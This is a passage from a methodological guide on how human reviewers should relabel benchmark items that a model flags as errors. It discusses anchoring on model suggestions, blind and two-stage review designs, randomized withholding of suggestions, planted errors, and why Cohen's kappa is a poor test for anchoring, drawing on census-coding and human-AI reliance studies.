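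| Method | Original coder's estimated error rate |
|---|---|
| Expert working blind (best measure of the truth) | 4.27% |
| Three coders working independently | 3.75% |
| Dependent verification | 3.67% |
| Two independent coders, with an expert settling their differences | 3.05% |

The error total makes dependent verification look nearly as good as three independent coders only because the verifiers' two kinds of mistake almost cancelled out. The original coders had made 1,180 errors. The dependent verifiers found 811 of them and missed 369, or 31%, but they also marked 357 correct codes as wrong, so they counted 1,168 errors. (Harris and French then lowered the estimate from 4.24% to 3.67%, because in normal practice a verifier could change an ambiguous code without counting it as an error.) Even if the center had adopted every change and the verifiers had found the right code for each real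 error they caught, 726 codes would still have been wrong, a reduction of less than two-fifths.

These verifiers also worked under unusually good conditions. They were among the best coders in the unit, they knew that researchers would study their work, and nobody was timing them. In 1973, by contrast, coders could win cash awards for volume, verifiers retyped only the records they changed, and hardly anyone reviewed the verifiers' work. Dependent verification put the error rate at 2.5% that year, compared with 3.2% under independent verification the next year, with nearly the same staff and instructions.

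The experts' results bear more directly on relabeling, because the same six people worked in both roles on different batches. After the adjustment for their own mistakes, they found an error rate of 4.27% when they worked blind and 3.60% when they could see two earlier coders' work, so even the best coders in the unit appear to have missed more errors when they could see someone else's answer. But they made more mistakes of their own when they worked blind, at a rate of 1.26% against 0.56%. That comparison is somewhat unfair to blind work, because Harris and French decided who had made a mistake partly by checking against the codes that the other expert had seen. Still, blind reviewers make some mistakes that seeing another answer would have prevented, which is a reason not to let a single blind reviewer change a key.

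Dependent verification did worse in Sweden, especially on difficult codes. Lyberg (1986), in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, describes an evaluation of the 1965 census in which three skilled coders independently recoded a sample of forms. The evaluators treated the majority's code as correct. On an easy question, a person's relationship to the head of the household, verification had cut errors by 53%, from 19 to 9. On the person's industry, which needed a three-digit code, it had cut them by 34%, from 80 to 53.

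Some of the remaining "errors" may have been defensible codes that the majority did not choose, so the method was probably a little better than these figures suggest. Even so, Statistics Sweden's rule of thumb was that a dependent check would miss half of all wrong codes, and the office had mostly abandoned the method by the time of Lyberg's memo. Flagged benchmark items are more like the industry codes than the household question.

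### Only the item

It is safest to show reviewers only the question and any answer options, without marking the key or the model's choice. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues used this method in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) on four datasets that ask whether a short text is consistent with its source. They flagged the items on which the combined answer of two models, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, differed from the key. Two of the researchers then judged the flagged items separately, in shuffled order and without seeing either label, before discussing their disagreements.

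Going by the error rates published for each dataset, the experts found the key wrong on about 84 of 182 flagged items, or 46%. If they were right, a reviewer who deferred to the models would have replaced about 98 correct keys with wrong ones.

Hiding both labels prevents reviewers from anchoring on them, but it can't correct a biased choice of items. The two experts reviewed only flagged items, so the models' combined score could not fall. GPT-4 went from third to first among nine models, and its score rose from 0.81 to 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o, which had no part in the flagging, rose from 0.81 to 0.91. Much of GPT-4's gain may therefore be real, though two models from the same company could share mistakes. The experts had designed the study, so they presumably knew that every item they saw was disputed. Mixing in some unflagged items would have prevented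 this.

Blind review takes the most time, since each reviewer has to work out every answer. At ten minutes an item, two people need about 33 hours between them for 100 items. Lyberg describes how the United States and Sweden both limited this time in their 1970 censuses. Two people coded each case, and a third stepped in only if they disagreed.

Census offices also had to mask codes on paper forms or copy the forms. Software makes hiding a label easy, but open-ended questions bring a new difficulty, because someone has to decide whether "one half of the tosses" and "0.5" are the same answer. That person should not know which answer came from the model, since knowing can reintroduce the bias that hiding the label from the reviewer was meant to prevent.

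Blind review should be the default when a specialist can answer the question in a reasonable time and the organizers will use the new answer keys to score the model that suggested changes. It works poorly when the reviewer can't be expected to know all the possible answers.

### Both labels, without names

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, including more than a hundred breeds of dog, and few people could name the right one unprompted. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) dealt with this by giving crowdworkers two candidates, the existing label and the one an algorithm preferred, in random order and without saying which was which. For images, the workers also saw sample pictures from each class. They could choose either label, both or neither. Across the datasets in the study, the workers confirmed about half of the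 suspected errors.

With this screen, a reviewer can't favor the key because it is official or the suggestion because it came from a capable model. The random order also keeps a habit of choosing the first option from favoring either one. But she still sees the suggestion, and seeing two candidates may stop her from thinking of a third. The "neither" button lets her reject both, but she has to notice the need for it herself. Without Northcutt and colleagues' "both" button, an item with two defensible answers would look like an error in either the key or the suggestion.

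Seeing both candidate labels can help a reviewer. If she sees 1 and 2 as the candidates for the coin question, she will probably ask whether the final toss counts, which decides the answer. A reviewer working without seeing the labels might misread the question and never notice that issue.

Showing reviewers the key and the model's answer without naming the sources requires two precautions. In a review that mixes flagged and unflagged items, the model's answer matches the key on every unflagged item, so the organizers need to add a plausible wrong answer to make up the pair. They should also put both answers in the same form, because reviewers can tell the source from the style if the key is "2" and the model's answer is a full sentence with formatted mathematics.

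Unnamed pairs make sense when there are many categories, or when a reviewer can judge an answer much more easily than produce one. In an ordinary multiple-choice question, she can already see all the options, so marking out two of them mostly biases her toward them.

### One candidate to approve

Asking reviewers whether a single label is right is quicker still, but how the question is framed can affect the final labels. ImageNet's builders searched the web for pictures of each class, then asked crowdworkers whether each picture contained an object of that class. If a search for "monitor" returned a photograph of a desk with a monitor on it, a worker would truthfully say yes without being asked whether "desk" or "keyboard" described the picture better.

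In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues asked people about several possible labels for the same picture. People often accepted more than one, and sometimes preferred a label other than ImageNet's. Many pictures contained objects from several classes. If a picture showed a desk but had been found by searching for another object in it, a model that answered "desk" would be marked wrong.

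When people relabel a dataset, a reviewer who sees only the model's answer to an ambiguous question will approve it if she finds it defensible, and the organizers may then record an error in the answer key. She might have approved the key's answer if they had shown her that instead, so the outcome on such questions depends on which label they show.

This method is essentially dependent verification, and the survey offices' results are a fair guide to how many errors it misses. It can still serve as a cheap first pass for obvious errors, like the misspelled numbers that most of the crowdworkers caught in the emissions experiment, but it shouldn't determine the final label for hard items.

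If reviewers have to see the existing labels, the organizer should think carefully about who labels and who checks. Suppose that half of the available people make errors on 20% of items and half on 10%, and that a checker from either group catches half of the errors. Lyberg points out that if the weaker group codes and the stronger group checks, 10% of the final codes will be wrong. If the groups swap jobs, only 5% will be. He says managers seemed to resist having the stronger group code. His calculation assumes that stronger checkers catch no more errors than weaker ones, which won't hold for every task. But in relabeling too, the best specialists are probably more useful answering the questions themselves than approving a model's answers.

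### The suggestion with reasons, and the answer already filled in

Organizers often add the model's explanation, hoping reviewers will spot bad reasoning. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, describe earlier studies in which this did not work. When the AI was wrong, people who could read its explanation still did worse on average than they would have without its help. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people seldom study each explanation and instead form a general impression of the system's competence, which the mere presence of an explanation can improve.

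A reviewer who has to give a reason for the new key can also use the model's explanation instead of writing her own. In the version of the coin question where the key is right, the model's argument for 1 is clear and correctly calculated, so a reviewer who copied it into the record would leave a convincing justification for a mistake. The model's reasons are most useful when the reviewer has already committed to an answer, or when they point to something she can check herself.

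Reviewers are swayed most when the screen already has the answer filled in. Accepting it takes one click or none, while changing it takes several. Harris and French list this extra work among the usual explanations for why dependent verifiers let errors stand. Requiring people to act to approve each label is a weak defense, since the students in Berzak and colleagues' study had to delete a mark on every line and their annotations still moved towards the parser's.

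Pre-filling labels with a model's answers makes sense when the model is nearly always right, its errors are easy to see and there is a lot to label. Grammar tags and the names in a pathology report meet these conditions, but flagged items meet none of them.

### Answer first, then see the suggestion

Organizers can keep much of the benefit of a suggestion by showing it late. A workable procedure has two stages:

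1. The reviewer sees only the item. She records an answer and a short reason, such as a calculation, a rule or a passage from a source.
2. When she has finished the whole batch, the software locks her answers and shows her the suggested label wherever it differs from hers.
3. She may change an answer, but she has to write down what she had got wrong. The software keeps both answers and the time of each.
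4. Every item that she changed goes to a second person, who has not seen the suggestion, the key or the first reviewer's answers, and who works it from the beginning.

The changed answer replaces the key only if the second person also arrives at it. If the reviewer never changed her answer and it matches the key, the key stays. If her first answer matches the suggestion, she reached it without help, which is much better evidence than if she had seen the suggestion and approved it. She and the model could still have made the same mistake, so a second blind answer is worth getting here too if the budget allows.

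The software should wait until the end of the batch to show the model's answers. A reviewer who sees the model's answer after each question will soon learn which labels it tends to give, and may put less effort into a first answer knowing that the model's is easy to see. The medical experts in Schulz and colleagues' study may have kept some of the model's labeling patterns even after the suggestions stopped.

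The experiment by Buçinca and colleagues shows why the second person is necessary. They asked 199 crowdworkers to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in photographed meals and choose a substitute with a similar flavor. A simulated AI suggested what to replace and was wrong on a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first: answering before they saw the suggestion, with a chance to revise afterward; clicking a button to see it; or waiting 30 seconds for it.

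When the AI was wrong, people using one of these three designs followed it to the wrong ingredient 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw the suggestion at once. They chose the right ingredient more often too, but people with no AI did far better than either group:

| What participants saw | Right ingredient when the AI was right | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
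| No AI | about 40% | 49% |
| Suggestion at once | about 72% | 8% |
| One of the three delaying designs | about 67% | 27% |

The middle column is a rough calculation from the participants' overall accuracy and the AI's 25% error rate.

Buçinca and colleagues report the three delaying designs together and found no significant differences among them. Their experiment is therefore good evidence for slowing people down but only indirect evidence for having them answer first, since a button or a half-minute wait may have worked just as well. They do, however, mention an earlier study in which people made better decisions when they saw the advice after answering on their own.

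People who answered first were still swayed by wrong suggestions. On the meals that the AI got wrong, they presumably began about as well as people with no AI, who got 49% right. If they ended near the pooled figure of 27%, seeing the suggestion made them lose nearly half of their correct answers. A relabeling that recorded only the final answer would put these errors into the answer keys. Logging the first answer preserves what the reviewer thought before she saw the suggestion, and involving the second person means that answer can still become the final label.

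The table also gives a rough idea of when a suggestion is worth showing at all. If the rates stayed the same however many suggestions were right, people would do best with no AI when fewer than about 45% of suggestions were right, with a delaying design between about 45% and 79%, and with an immediate suggestion above that. The models in Nahum and colleagues' study were right on about 46% of the flagged items, close to the point where a suggestion stops helping.

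These thresholds come from crowdworkers who got fewer than half of the answers right on their own. A specialist who would get most items right without help has less to gain from a suggestion, so the blind screen should be the better choice for her over a wider range. In Land's audit, by contrast, most of the flagged items really were mislabeled or subjective, so withholding the suggestion would waste more good information.

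Reviewers may not like the procedure. Buçinca and colleagues' participants rated the designs that delayed the suggestion as more complex than the one that showed it immediately, and people generally relied less on wrong suggestions in the designs they liked and trusted less. Organizers who ask reviewers whether they found the screen helpful may therefore choose the wrong one. On meals that the AI got wrong, the improvement in complete answers, including the substitute, was clear only among people who said they enjoyed demanding mental work.

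The extra labor is modest. If the reviewer spends ten minutes on each of 100 items and changes 20 answers, her work takes about 17 hours and the second person adds a little over three. Two fully blind reviewers would take 33 hours and give every item a second opinion. They are the better choice if the budget allows. Otherwise, the two-stage procedure is a reasonable compromise.

### Errors that are hard to find without the model's argument

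A serious objection to blind review is that reviewers can miss errors they would easily confirm if someone pointed them out. Suppose a benchmark's answer key marks a 40-line proof as valid, but a model flags that line 23 divides by *a* − *b* after line 4 has set *a* equal to *b*. Anyone who knows algebra can confirm this in a minute, but a good mathematician reading without the hint may miss it after an hour. Under the two-stage procedure, the first reviewer would answer "valid", then see the model's argument and rightly change her mind. The second reviewer, who doesn't see the argument, might well answer "valid" too, and the wrong label would stay in place.

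Experts overlook flaws of this kind, even in short texts. When the two experts in Nahum and colleagues' study discussed their disagreements, 69.3% of the label changes were from "consistent" to "inconsistent". One expert had found a contradiction that the other had missed, and pointing it out was enough to change the other's mind. A strict rule against showing arguments would prevent this kind of help.

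Explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make an answer easier to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, with five experiments in which people looked for a maze's exit with help from a simulated AI. The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against the effort of doing the task themselves or simply trusting the AI. Explanations helped when the maze was hard to solve alone and the explanation made the suggested exit quick to verify. People had less reason to engage with an explanation that was hard to follow.

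The pointer to line 23 passes this test because it saves an hour of reading and leaves only a minute of algebra. The organizers can give the second person that benefit without telling her which line is in dispute or what the model's verdict was. They could ask her whether lines 9, 23 and 31 each follow from the lines before them. Lines 9 and 31 are sound, as far as anyone knows. If she finds the division by zero, the new key will be based on her own check.

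This variant needs testing on real benchmark items before anyone relies on it. It takes more preparation than a blind review, and asking a reviewer about particular lines may make her suspicious of sound ones. But it influences where she looks more than what she concludes, and her answers on the two sound lines show whether she is finding fault with every line.

Pointing works only when the mistake is in a particular place. In the coin question, each step of the model's bad argument is correct but the final toss is missing, so there is no false line to point to. Buçinca and colleagues' participants faced a similar problem. The explanation listed the ingredients that the AI had recognized, and when the explanation was wrong, it left out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. Participants could have caught the error by comparing the list with the photograph, but most of those who saw the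 suggestion from the start followed it anyway.

The organizers should treat an argument that a key is wrong differently from an argument that the model's answer is right. The first may depend on a single step or counterexample that a reviewer can test. The second depends on every step being correct and nothing being left out. Rereading is a poor check of that, so the second person should derive the answer by another route. In the coin question, she could simulate a few thousand runs of tosses and take the average. If line 23 is faulty, that settles the key only because the question was whether the proof is valid. When a question asks for a number, a flaw in the reference solution shows that the solution is unreliable, but the model's number still needs its own check.

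### Settling disagreements

Blind reviewers will often disagree, and a majority vote is less reliable than it looks. In Harris and French's study, the code chosen by at least two of the three original coders was correct about 98% of the time, but most of those cases were unanimous. In the 2,556 cases where only two agreed, the blind expert accepted the majority's code about 80% of the time and the minority's about 23%, sometimes accepting both. On certificates that at least one expert considered ambiguous, she accepted the minority's code in 41% of the splits. Flagged items are likely to be similarly difficult, so those with a two-to-one vote should get a closer look.

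Lyberg gives an example of how a majority can go wrong. A coding manual says to enter 111 for a certain diagnosis, and a later instruction says to change it to 123 if a second diagnosis appears. Two coders who stop at the first instruction will outvote the one who read on, and the office will record the error as hers. If all three had written down the rule they used, anyone comparing their reasons would have seen who was right. The reasons that reviewers record in the first stage are mainly useful for this kind of comparison.

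When two reviewers disagree, they should exchange their written reasons before they talk, with any mention of the model removed. If one reason cites a rule or a calculation that the other reviewer overlooked, that may settle the disagreement. If not, they can discuss it, as the experts in Nahum and colleagues' study did. Discussion raised those experts' agreement on 222 items from 75.7% to 93.2%, reducing the number of disagreements from about 54 to about 15.

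Higher agreement doesn't prove that the answers improved, because one person may defer to a more confident colleague. Nahum and colleagues believe discussion made their labels better, and the overlooked contradictions support this, but they had no outside standard to compare the labels with. The organizers should keep the answers from before the discussion and publish how many changed, so others can judge how much persuasion affected the final keys.

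A few disagreements will remain. Nahum and colleagues suggest that the disagreements they found may reflect real differences in how people read a text, and forcing a single correct answer onto such an item creates a new error. The organizers can accept both answers, rewrite the question or remove it, but they should choose the rule before they know which models would gain from it.

An adjudicator who sees only the disagreements will miss any mistake that both reviewers made. In the death-certificate study, the expert would have settled the two coders' 2,055 differences but not seen the errors they agreed on, which is why this arrangement produced the study's lowest estimate, 3.05% against a true rate of 4.27%. Lyberg mentions tests in which 0.7% to 1.8% of agreed occupation codes were wrong, and the rate on hard benchmark questions could be considerably higher. Sending the adjudicator a random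 sample of the agreed items, mixed in with the disputed ones, would let the organizers estimate how often agreed labels are wrong.

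## Measuring anchoring in a review

Even with a well-designed screen, organizers can't assume that the suggestions had little effect on the final labels. They need to measure the effect in their own review, because acceptance rates vary so much with the kind of error that rates from other studies are a poor substitute. They have to plan this measurement before the first reviewer starts.

### What to measure

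Consider only the items on which the suggested label is wrong. For these items:

Anchoring = P(final label = suggested label, when shown) − P(final label = suggested label, when hidden)

Suppose reviewers see 100 wrong suggestions and accept 30. If similar reviewers who never see the suggestions give the same wrong answer on 10 of the same 100 items, the anchoring effect is 20 percentage points. The other 10 points come from questions that mislead both people and models. In the coin question, for example, a reviewer might forget the final toss even without seeing the model's suggestion.

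A reviewer who looked only at the acceptance rate would attribute all 30 errors to the suggestions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice, which is the same as undercorrection. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) argues that this measure can include mistakes people would have made without the advice.

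Organizers need both the acceptance rate, which measures how many wrong keys the review let in, and the difference, which measures how many of those a blind screen would have kept out. If reviewers accept 30% of wrong suggestions but make the same mistakes 28% of the time unaided, hiding the suggestions will barely help, and the organizers should look for reviewers who know the subject better.

Doing the same subtraction for right suggestions measures the benefit of showing them. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates how often people follow a recommendation from how well they tell good recommendations from bad ones. A reviewer whose agreement with the model rises 20 points whether it is right or wrong is deferring to it, while one whose agreement rises 40 points on right suggestions and 5 on wrong ones is using it well.

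A two-stage review already provides the data for a related measure, because the software saves each reviewer's answers from before and after she sees the suggestion. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calculates a "switch fraction", the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when someone starts with the right answer and abandons it for wrong advice. It excludes cases where the first answer already matched the advice, because there is no way to tell whether the advice influenced the final answer. But these measures describe people who committed to an answer before seeing the suggestion. Someone who sees it from the start is probably easier to sway, so a low switch fraction doesn't justify showing the suggestion immediately.

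### Hiding the suggestion at random

The most direct test is to withhold the suggestion on half of the items. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) proposes a design of this kind, in which chance determines whether the decision-maker sees the AI's recommendation in each case. The design works even where a person must make every final decision, as in relabeling. In a review, it would go as follows:

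1. The organizers run the model before the review and store its suggestion for every item, including those on which they will hide it.
2. The software randomly picks half of each reviewer's items to show with the suggestion. The other half look the same except that the suggestion is missing.
3. Reviewers work through a single shuffled list. Everyone works in both conditions, so a careless reviewer adds errors to both.
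4. When they have finished, the organizers compare the final labels with the stored suggestions.
5. Specialists who have seen neither the suggestions nor the reviewers' labels work out the right answers.

The organizers can't skip the last step and treat the review's final labels as correct, because every wrong suggestion that a reviewer accepted would then count as correct and the measured harm would be zero.

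In the earlier 1,000-item example, the model's suggestions were right on 48 of the 166 flagged items and wrong on 118. Suppose the software splits these evenly, and reviewers find all the right answers in both conditions:

| Result | Suggestion shown | Suggestion hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged items | 83 | 83 |
| Final label matches a right suggestion | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Final label matches a wrong suggestion | 18 of 59 | 6 of 59 |

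Anchoring is 18/59 − 6/59, or about 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 34.

The specialists can save time by judging only the 72 items whose final label matches the suggestion. The organizers then won't know that each half contained 59 wrong suggestions, but random assignment makes the number similar in both halves, so comparing 18 wrong keys with 6 is still fair. Before the specialists start, the organizers can already see that the final label matched the suggestion on 42 items in one half and 30 in the other. They can tell from this difference that the suggestions influenced the labels, but not whether the influence did any harm. Schroeder and colleagues found a difference of this kind, a jump from 40% to more than 80%.

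### How many items the test needs

To compare an acceptance rate p₁ when the suggestion is visible with a rate p₂ when it is hidden, the number of wrong suggestions needed in each condition is approximately:

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p̄ is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

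| Rate when shown | Rate when hidden | Wrong suggestions needed per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 20 |
| 30% | 10% | 62 |
| 15% | 5% | 141 |
| 30% | 20% | 294 |

The example has 59 wrong suggestions per condition, just short of the 62 it needs. Nahum and colleagues' 182 flagged items, with about 98 wrong suggestions, would have given 49 per condition. A review of ordinary size can therefore detect strong anchoring but will often miss moderate anchoring. If it finds no significant difference, the organizers should report the interval rather than claim there was no anchoring.

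The formula also treats every decision as independent. If two reviewers make all the decisions, the result may mostly reflect those two rather than reviewers in general. Using more reviewers, with fewer items each, would better show how much people vary.

Reviewers may also learn the model's labeling patterns from the suggestions they see and apply them to items shown without suggestions, as the medical experts in Schulz and colleagues' study may have done. That would shrink the difference between the two conditions and lead the organizers to underestimate anchoring. Schroeder and colleagues avoided the problem by recruiting 410 annotators and putting each in only one condition. A benchmark that depends on a handful of specialists can't do that, so its organizers should treat the measured difference as a likely minimum.

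### Planting errors

Random hiding works badly when the model is right on most of the flagged items, because there are too few wrong suggestions to count. The organizers can then plant some:

1. They choose items whose keys are certain, for example because a program has verified the answer or several specialists have independently derived it.
2. They run the suggesting model on these items, repeatedly if necessary, and collect its real mistakes along with the explanations it gave for them.
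3. They mix these items in with the ordinary flagged ones and randomly hide half of the planted suggestions.
4. After the review, they count how often the final label matches the planted error in each condition, then restore the known keys.

The planted errors should be real mistakes because invented ones may be much easier or harder to catch. Organizers who planted only typing errors, which most participants in the emissions experiment caught, would underestimate how often reviewers miss errors. Even real mistakes may produce an underestimate, since items whose correct labels are certain tend to be easy to check.

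If the organizers plant so many wrong suggestions that reviewers stop trusting the model, they will measure anchoring among reviewers who are more suspicious than usual. The organizers should tell reviewers beforehand that the review contains checks, but not how many or where.

Suppose reviewers accept 9 of 30 planted errors. The acceptance rate is 30%, with a 95% interval from about 17% to 48%. This is a Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small samples than the usual estimate plus or minus two standard errors. If reviewers make the same mistake on 3 of another 30 items with the suggestion hidden, the difference is 20 points, with an interval from about −1 to 39. Thirty items in each condition are enough to estimate the acceptance rate roughly, but too few to establish that anchoring occurred.

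Ordinary attention checks are no substitute for measuring anchoring. Schroeder and colleagues gave each annotator two quotes whose labels nearly everyone had agreed on beforehand. Annotators failed 11.6% of these checks, and the rate did not differ significantly between those who saw suggestions and those who didn't, even though the suggestions had a large effect on the labels. The checks could identify annotators who weren't reading, but not those who read carefully and accepted a plausible but wrong suggestion.

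### Why agreement between reviewers is a poor measure

Many projects test for anchoring by asking whether reviewers agree with one another more when they see suggestions. They usually report Cohen's kappa, which adjusts the agreement between two reviewers for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which they agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels independently at her usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), people generally consider values above 0.6 acceptable and above 0.8 strong.

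Kappa can't distinguish agreement on the right answer from agreement on the same wrong one. Suppose two reviewers judge whether each of 100 proofs is valid, and each says "valid" half the time, so that p_e is 0.5:

| Result on 100 proofs | Suggestion hidden | Suggestion shown |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 66 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 24 |
| One right, one wrong | 32 | 10 |
| Each reviewer's accuracy | 80% | 71% |
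| Cohen's kappa | 0.36 | 0.80 |

The suggestions more than double kappa while lowering accuracy by nine points, because the reviewers now make the same mistakes.

Kappa can also stay the same while suggestions make reviewers less accurate. If the reviewers had agreed on 85 right answers and 5 wrong ones without suggestions, and on 75 right and 15 wrong with them, kappa would be 0.80 both times, but accuracy would fall from 90% to 80%. So neither a rise in agreement nor a lack of change is enough to show whether the suggestions did harm.

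Lopsided labels can also make kappa low even when reviewers agree on most items. If one reviewer calls all 100 proofs valid and the other calls 95 valid, they agree 95% of the time, but chance agreement is also 95%, so kappa is 0. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.000 on tasks where one annotator chose the dominant label every time. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a study of translated benchmarks, one set of labels had a kappa of 0.25 although all three annotators agreed on 84% of the items. Gwet's AC1, an alternative that is less sensitive to lopsided labels, was 0.88. *Gold vs. Translation* also calculates agreement from the labels that annotators gave before any model-assisted review, so the model can't have inflated it.

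Comparing kappa across projects is also risky because projects estimate chance agreement differently. In the Czech grammar study, Mikulová and colleagues set chance agreement on a word's link at one divided by the average sentence length.

### Two studies that found no change in agreement

In *Digital Registrar*, Chow, Chang and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to extract details such as tumor grade and stage from 893 pathology reports. Two pathologists edited the model's draft for each report, and a third settled their disagreements. The team then scored the same model against the resulting labels and reported an average accuracy of 92.0%.

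An anonymous referee objected to an earlier version of the article because the first labels came from the model under evaluation. According to the published *Review Reports*, the referee asked for independently annotated samples or a measure of agreement such as Cohen's kappa. The revised article has both. The two pathologists labeled 196 of the reports without the model's draft, and the team compared kappa with and without the draft for each combination of pathologist, organ and field. Of the 93 combinations where the comparison was possible, kappa rose in 14, fell in 7 and did not change in 72. The average change was 0.015 and the median was zero.

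This is good evidence that the drafts did not create much of the pathologists' agreement, which was high (an average kappa of 0.84 with the drafts). Chow and colleagues go further and conclude that the drafts do not systematically anchor annotators on the model's output. The test can't support that conclusion because it doesn't measure how often the pathologists accepted a wrong draft. If both accepted the same wrong draft, they would still agree.

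There were also few wrong drafts to accept. The 196 reports covered ten organs, or about 20 reports each, and a model that is 92% accurate would make one or two mistakes per field in 20 reports. If a pathologist accepted 30% of those mistakes, a typical combination of organ and field would contain about half an accepted error, which could easily leave kappa unchanged.

Memory could also hide an effect, since the same pathologists labeled the same reports twice. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, physicians diagnosed 40 cases first without and then with a model's help. The paper lists reusing the cases without a break between rounds as a limitation, and warns against treating a nonsignificant result from a small sample as evidence of equivalence.

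Chow and colleagues could run a better test with the data they already have by scoring the model on the 196 reports twice, once against the labels that began as its drafts and once against the labels that the pathologists made without them. A higher score on the first set would suggest that the drafts had pulled the labels towards the model's, as Berzak and colleagues found with parsers. Chow and colleagues could also count how often the unaided labels matched the model's mistakes, which would give the anchoring measure directly.

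Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Sum of Its Parts*, ran a weaker test on a benchmark of hateful posts that combine text with an image. Three annotators put each post into one of six categories. They saw a model's separate judgments of the text and the image, each with an explanation, but no suggestion for the two together. To check for anchoring, the same annotators labeled 500 new posts without these hints. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version for more than two people), was 0.59 with hints and 0.57 without.

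The hints therefore probably didn't produce most of the agreement. But the two figures come from different posts, and the effect could be larger than it appears if the 500 new posts were easier. The annotators had also worked with the hints before the test, so they may have picked up some of the models' ways of judging posts.

Sun and colleagues put more weight on kappa reaching 0.94 in both conditions after filtering. We can learn very little about anchoring from this, because the filter removed disagreements, which raises agreement whether or not anyone saw a hint. It discarded posts on which the annotators had no majority, then those where the majority differed from the intended label.

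A more revealing test would use posts whose text and image are harmless separately but hateful together. On these posts, accurate hints for the two parts would both be "not hateful", and an annotator who relied on them would miss the combined meaning. If annotators with hints labeled more of these posts harmless than annotators without them, that would be evidence of anchoring, regardless of any change in kappa.

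### Labeling video faster and more alike

A video-labeling experiment has a better design than either of these studies. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026) asked 18 university volunteers to divide surveillance-style videos into events, name each event and mark it as normal or abnormal. Each volunteer labeled five videos from scratch and five others on which a model had already proposed events and labels, for a total of 180 sessions on 30 videos. The team balanced the order of the conditions, and nobody labeled the same video twice.

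The suggestions cut the average time from 190 to 146 seconds, or 23%. The analysis allowed for some people being faster and some videos taking longer, and put the saving between 12% and 33%. To compare the labels, Gutiérrez and colleagues used adjusted mutual information, which is 1 when two people divide and label a video identically and about 0 when they match only by chance:

| Measure | With suggestions | Without suggestions |
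|---|---|---|
| Match between pairs of annotators | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Match with the human consensus | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Spread of event start times | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| Spread of event end times | 1.21 | 2.10 |
| Variety of event labels (entropy) | 1.17 | 1.18 |

With suggestions, annotators agreed more closely on when events began and ended, but their labels were about as varied as without them. Gutiérrez and colleagues interpret this to mean that the suggestions mostly standardized the timing. They acknowledge that the higher agreement could also reflect anchoring.

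The match with the consensus is less reassuring than it looks because the team built each video's consensus from all six people who labeled it, including those who had seen the suggestions. If the suggestions biased those people's labels, they biased the consensus too. A consensus made only from unassisted sessions would have been a fairer standard.

Another of the paper's results suggests that the suggestions may have pulled people's labels toward the model's. The team used the same family of image model that had generated the suggestions to score how visually coherent the labeled events were. The score rose from 0.28 without suggestions to 0.41 with them, and it was higher in 25 of the 30 videos. The assisted labels therefore did much better on the model's measure of coherence, but matched the human consensus about as well as the unassisted labels did.

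Annotators accepted only 24% of the suggested events unchanged and changed the label on half of them. This rules out passive acceptance as the main explanation, but as Gutiérrez and colleagues note, people can edit a suggestion and still be anchored by its structure. No annotator deleted a suggested event. The clinicians in Levy and colleagues' study were also slightly hesitant to delete suggestions.

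The review is missing a measure of how often unassisted annotators produced the same events as the hidden suggestions, allowing for a second or two of difference in timing. The team could calculate this from its recordings. But because these videos have no established right answers, the result would show only how far the suggestions moved people, not whether they made the labels worse.

### What to do when the pull is large

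Before the review starts, the organizers should decide how much anchoring they will tolerate, so that the decision can't depend on which models would benefit. If anchoring makes reviewers 20 percentage points more likely to accept a wrong suggestion, 118 wrong suggestions will add about 24 wrong answers to the key. On a 1,000-item benchmark, that raises the suggesting model's score by about 2.4 points, which would matter if the models were two points apart but may not if they were ten points apart.

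When anchoring is too strong, the best remedy is to have reviewers who haven't seen the suggestions redo the affected items blind, starting with those where the first reviewer saw a suggestion and the final label matches it. In the 1,000-item example with every suggestion shown and an acceptance rate of 30%, there are about 83 such items, which would take one person about 14 hours at ten minutes each. If the organizers had hidden half of the suggestions, they would have about 42 to redo.

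Redoing only the accepted suggestions could lower the suggesting model's score but never raise it. Reviewers may also have rejected some correct suggestions, so the organizers should mix in a random sample of the rejected ones, and redo the rest if that sample contains many mistakes.

If nobody can redo the items, the organizers can use the planted errors to report a corrected range of scores. In the same example, reviewers accepted 83 suggestions and rejected 83, and the model's score after the review was 91.7%. Assume that all the rejected suggestions were wrong. If u is the share of wrong suggestions that reviewers accept, then:

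Wrong suggestions accepted = rejected suggestions × u / (1 − u)

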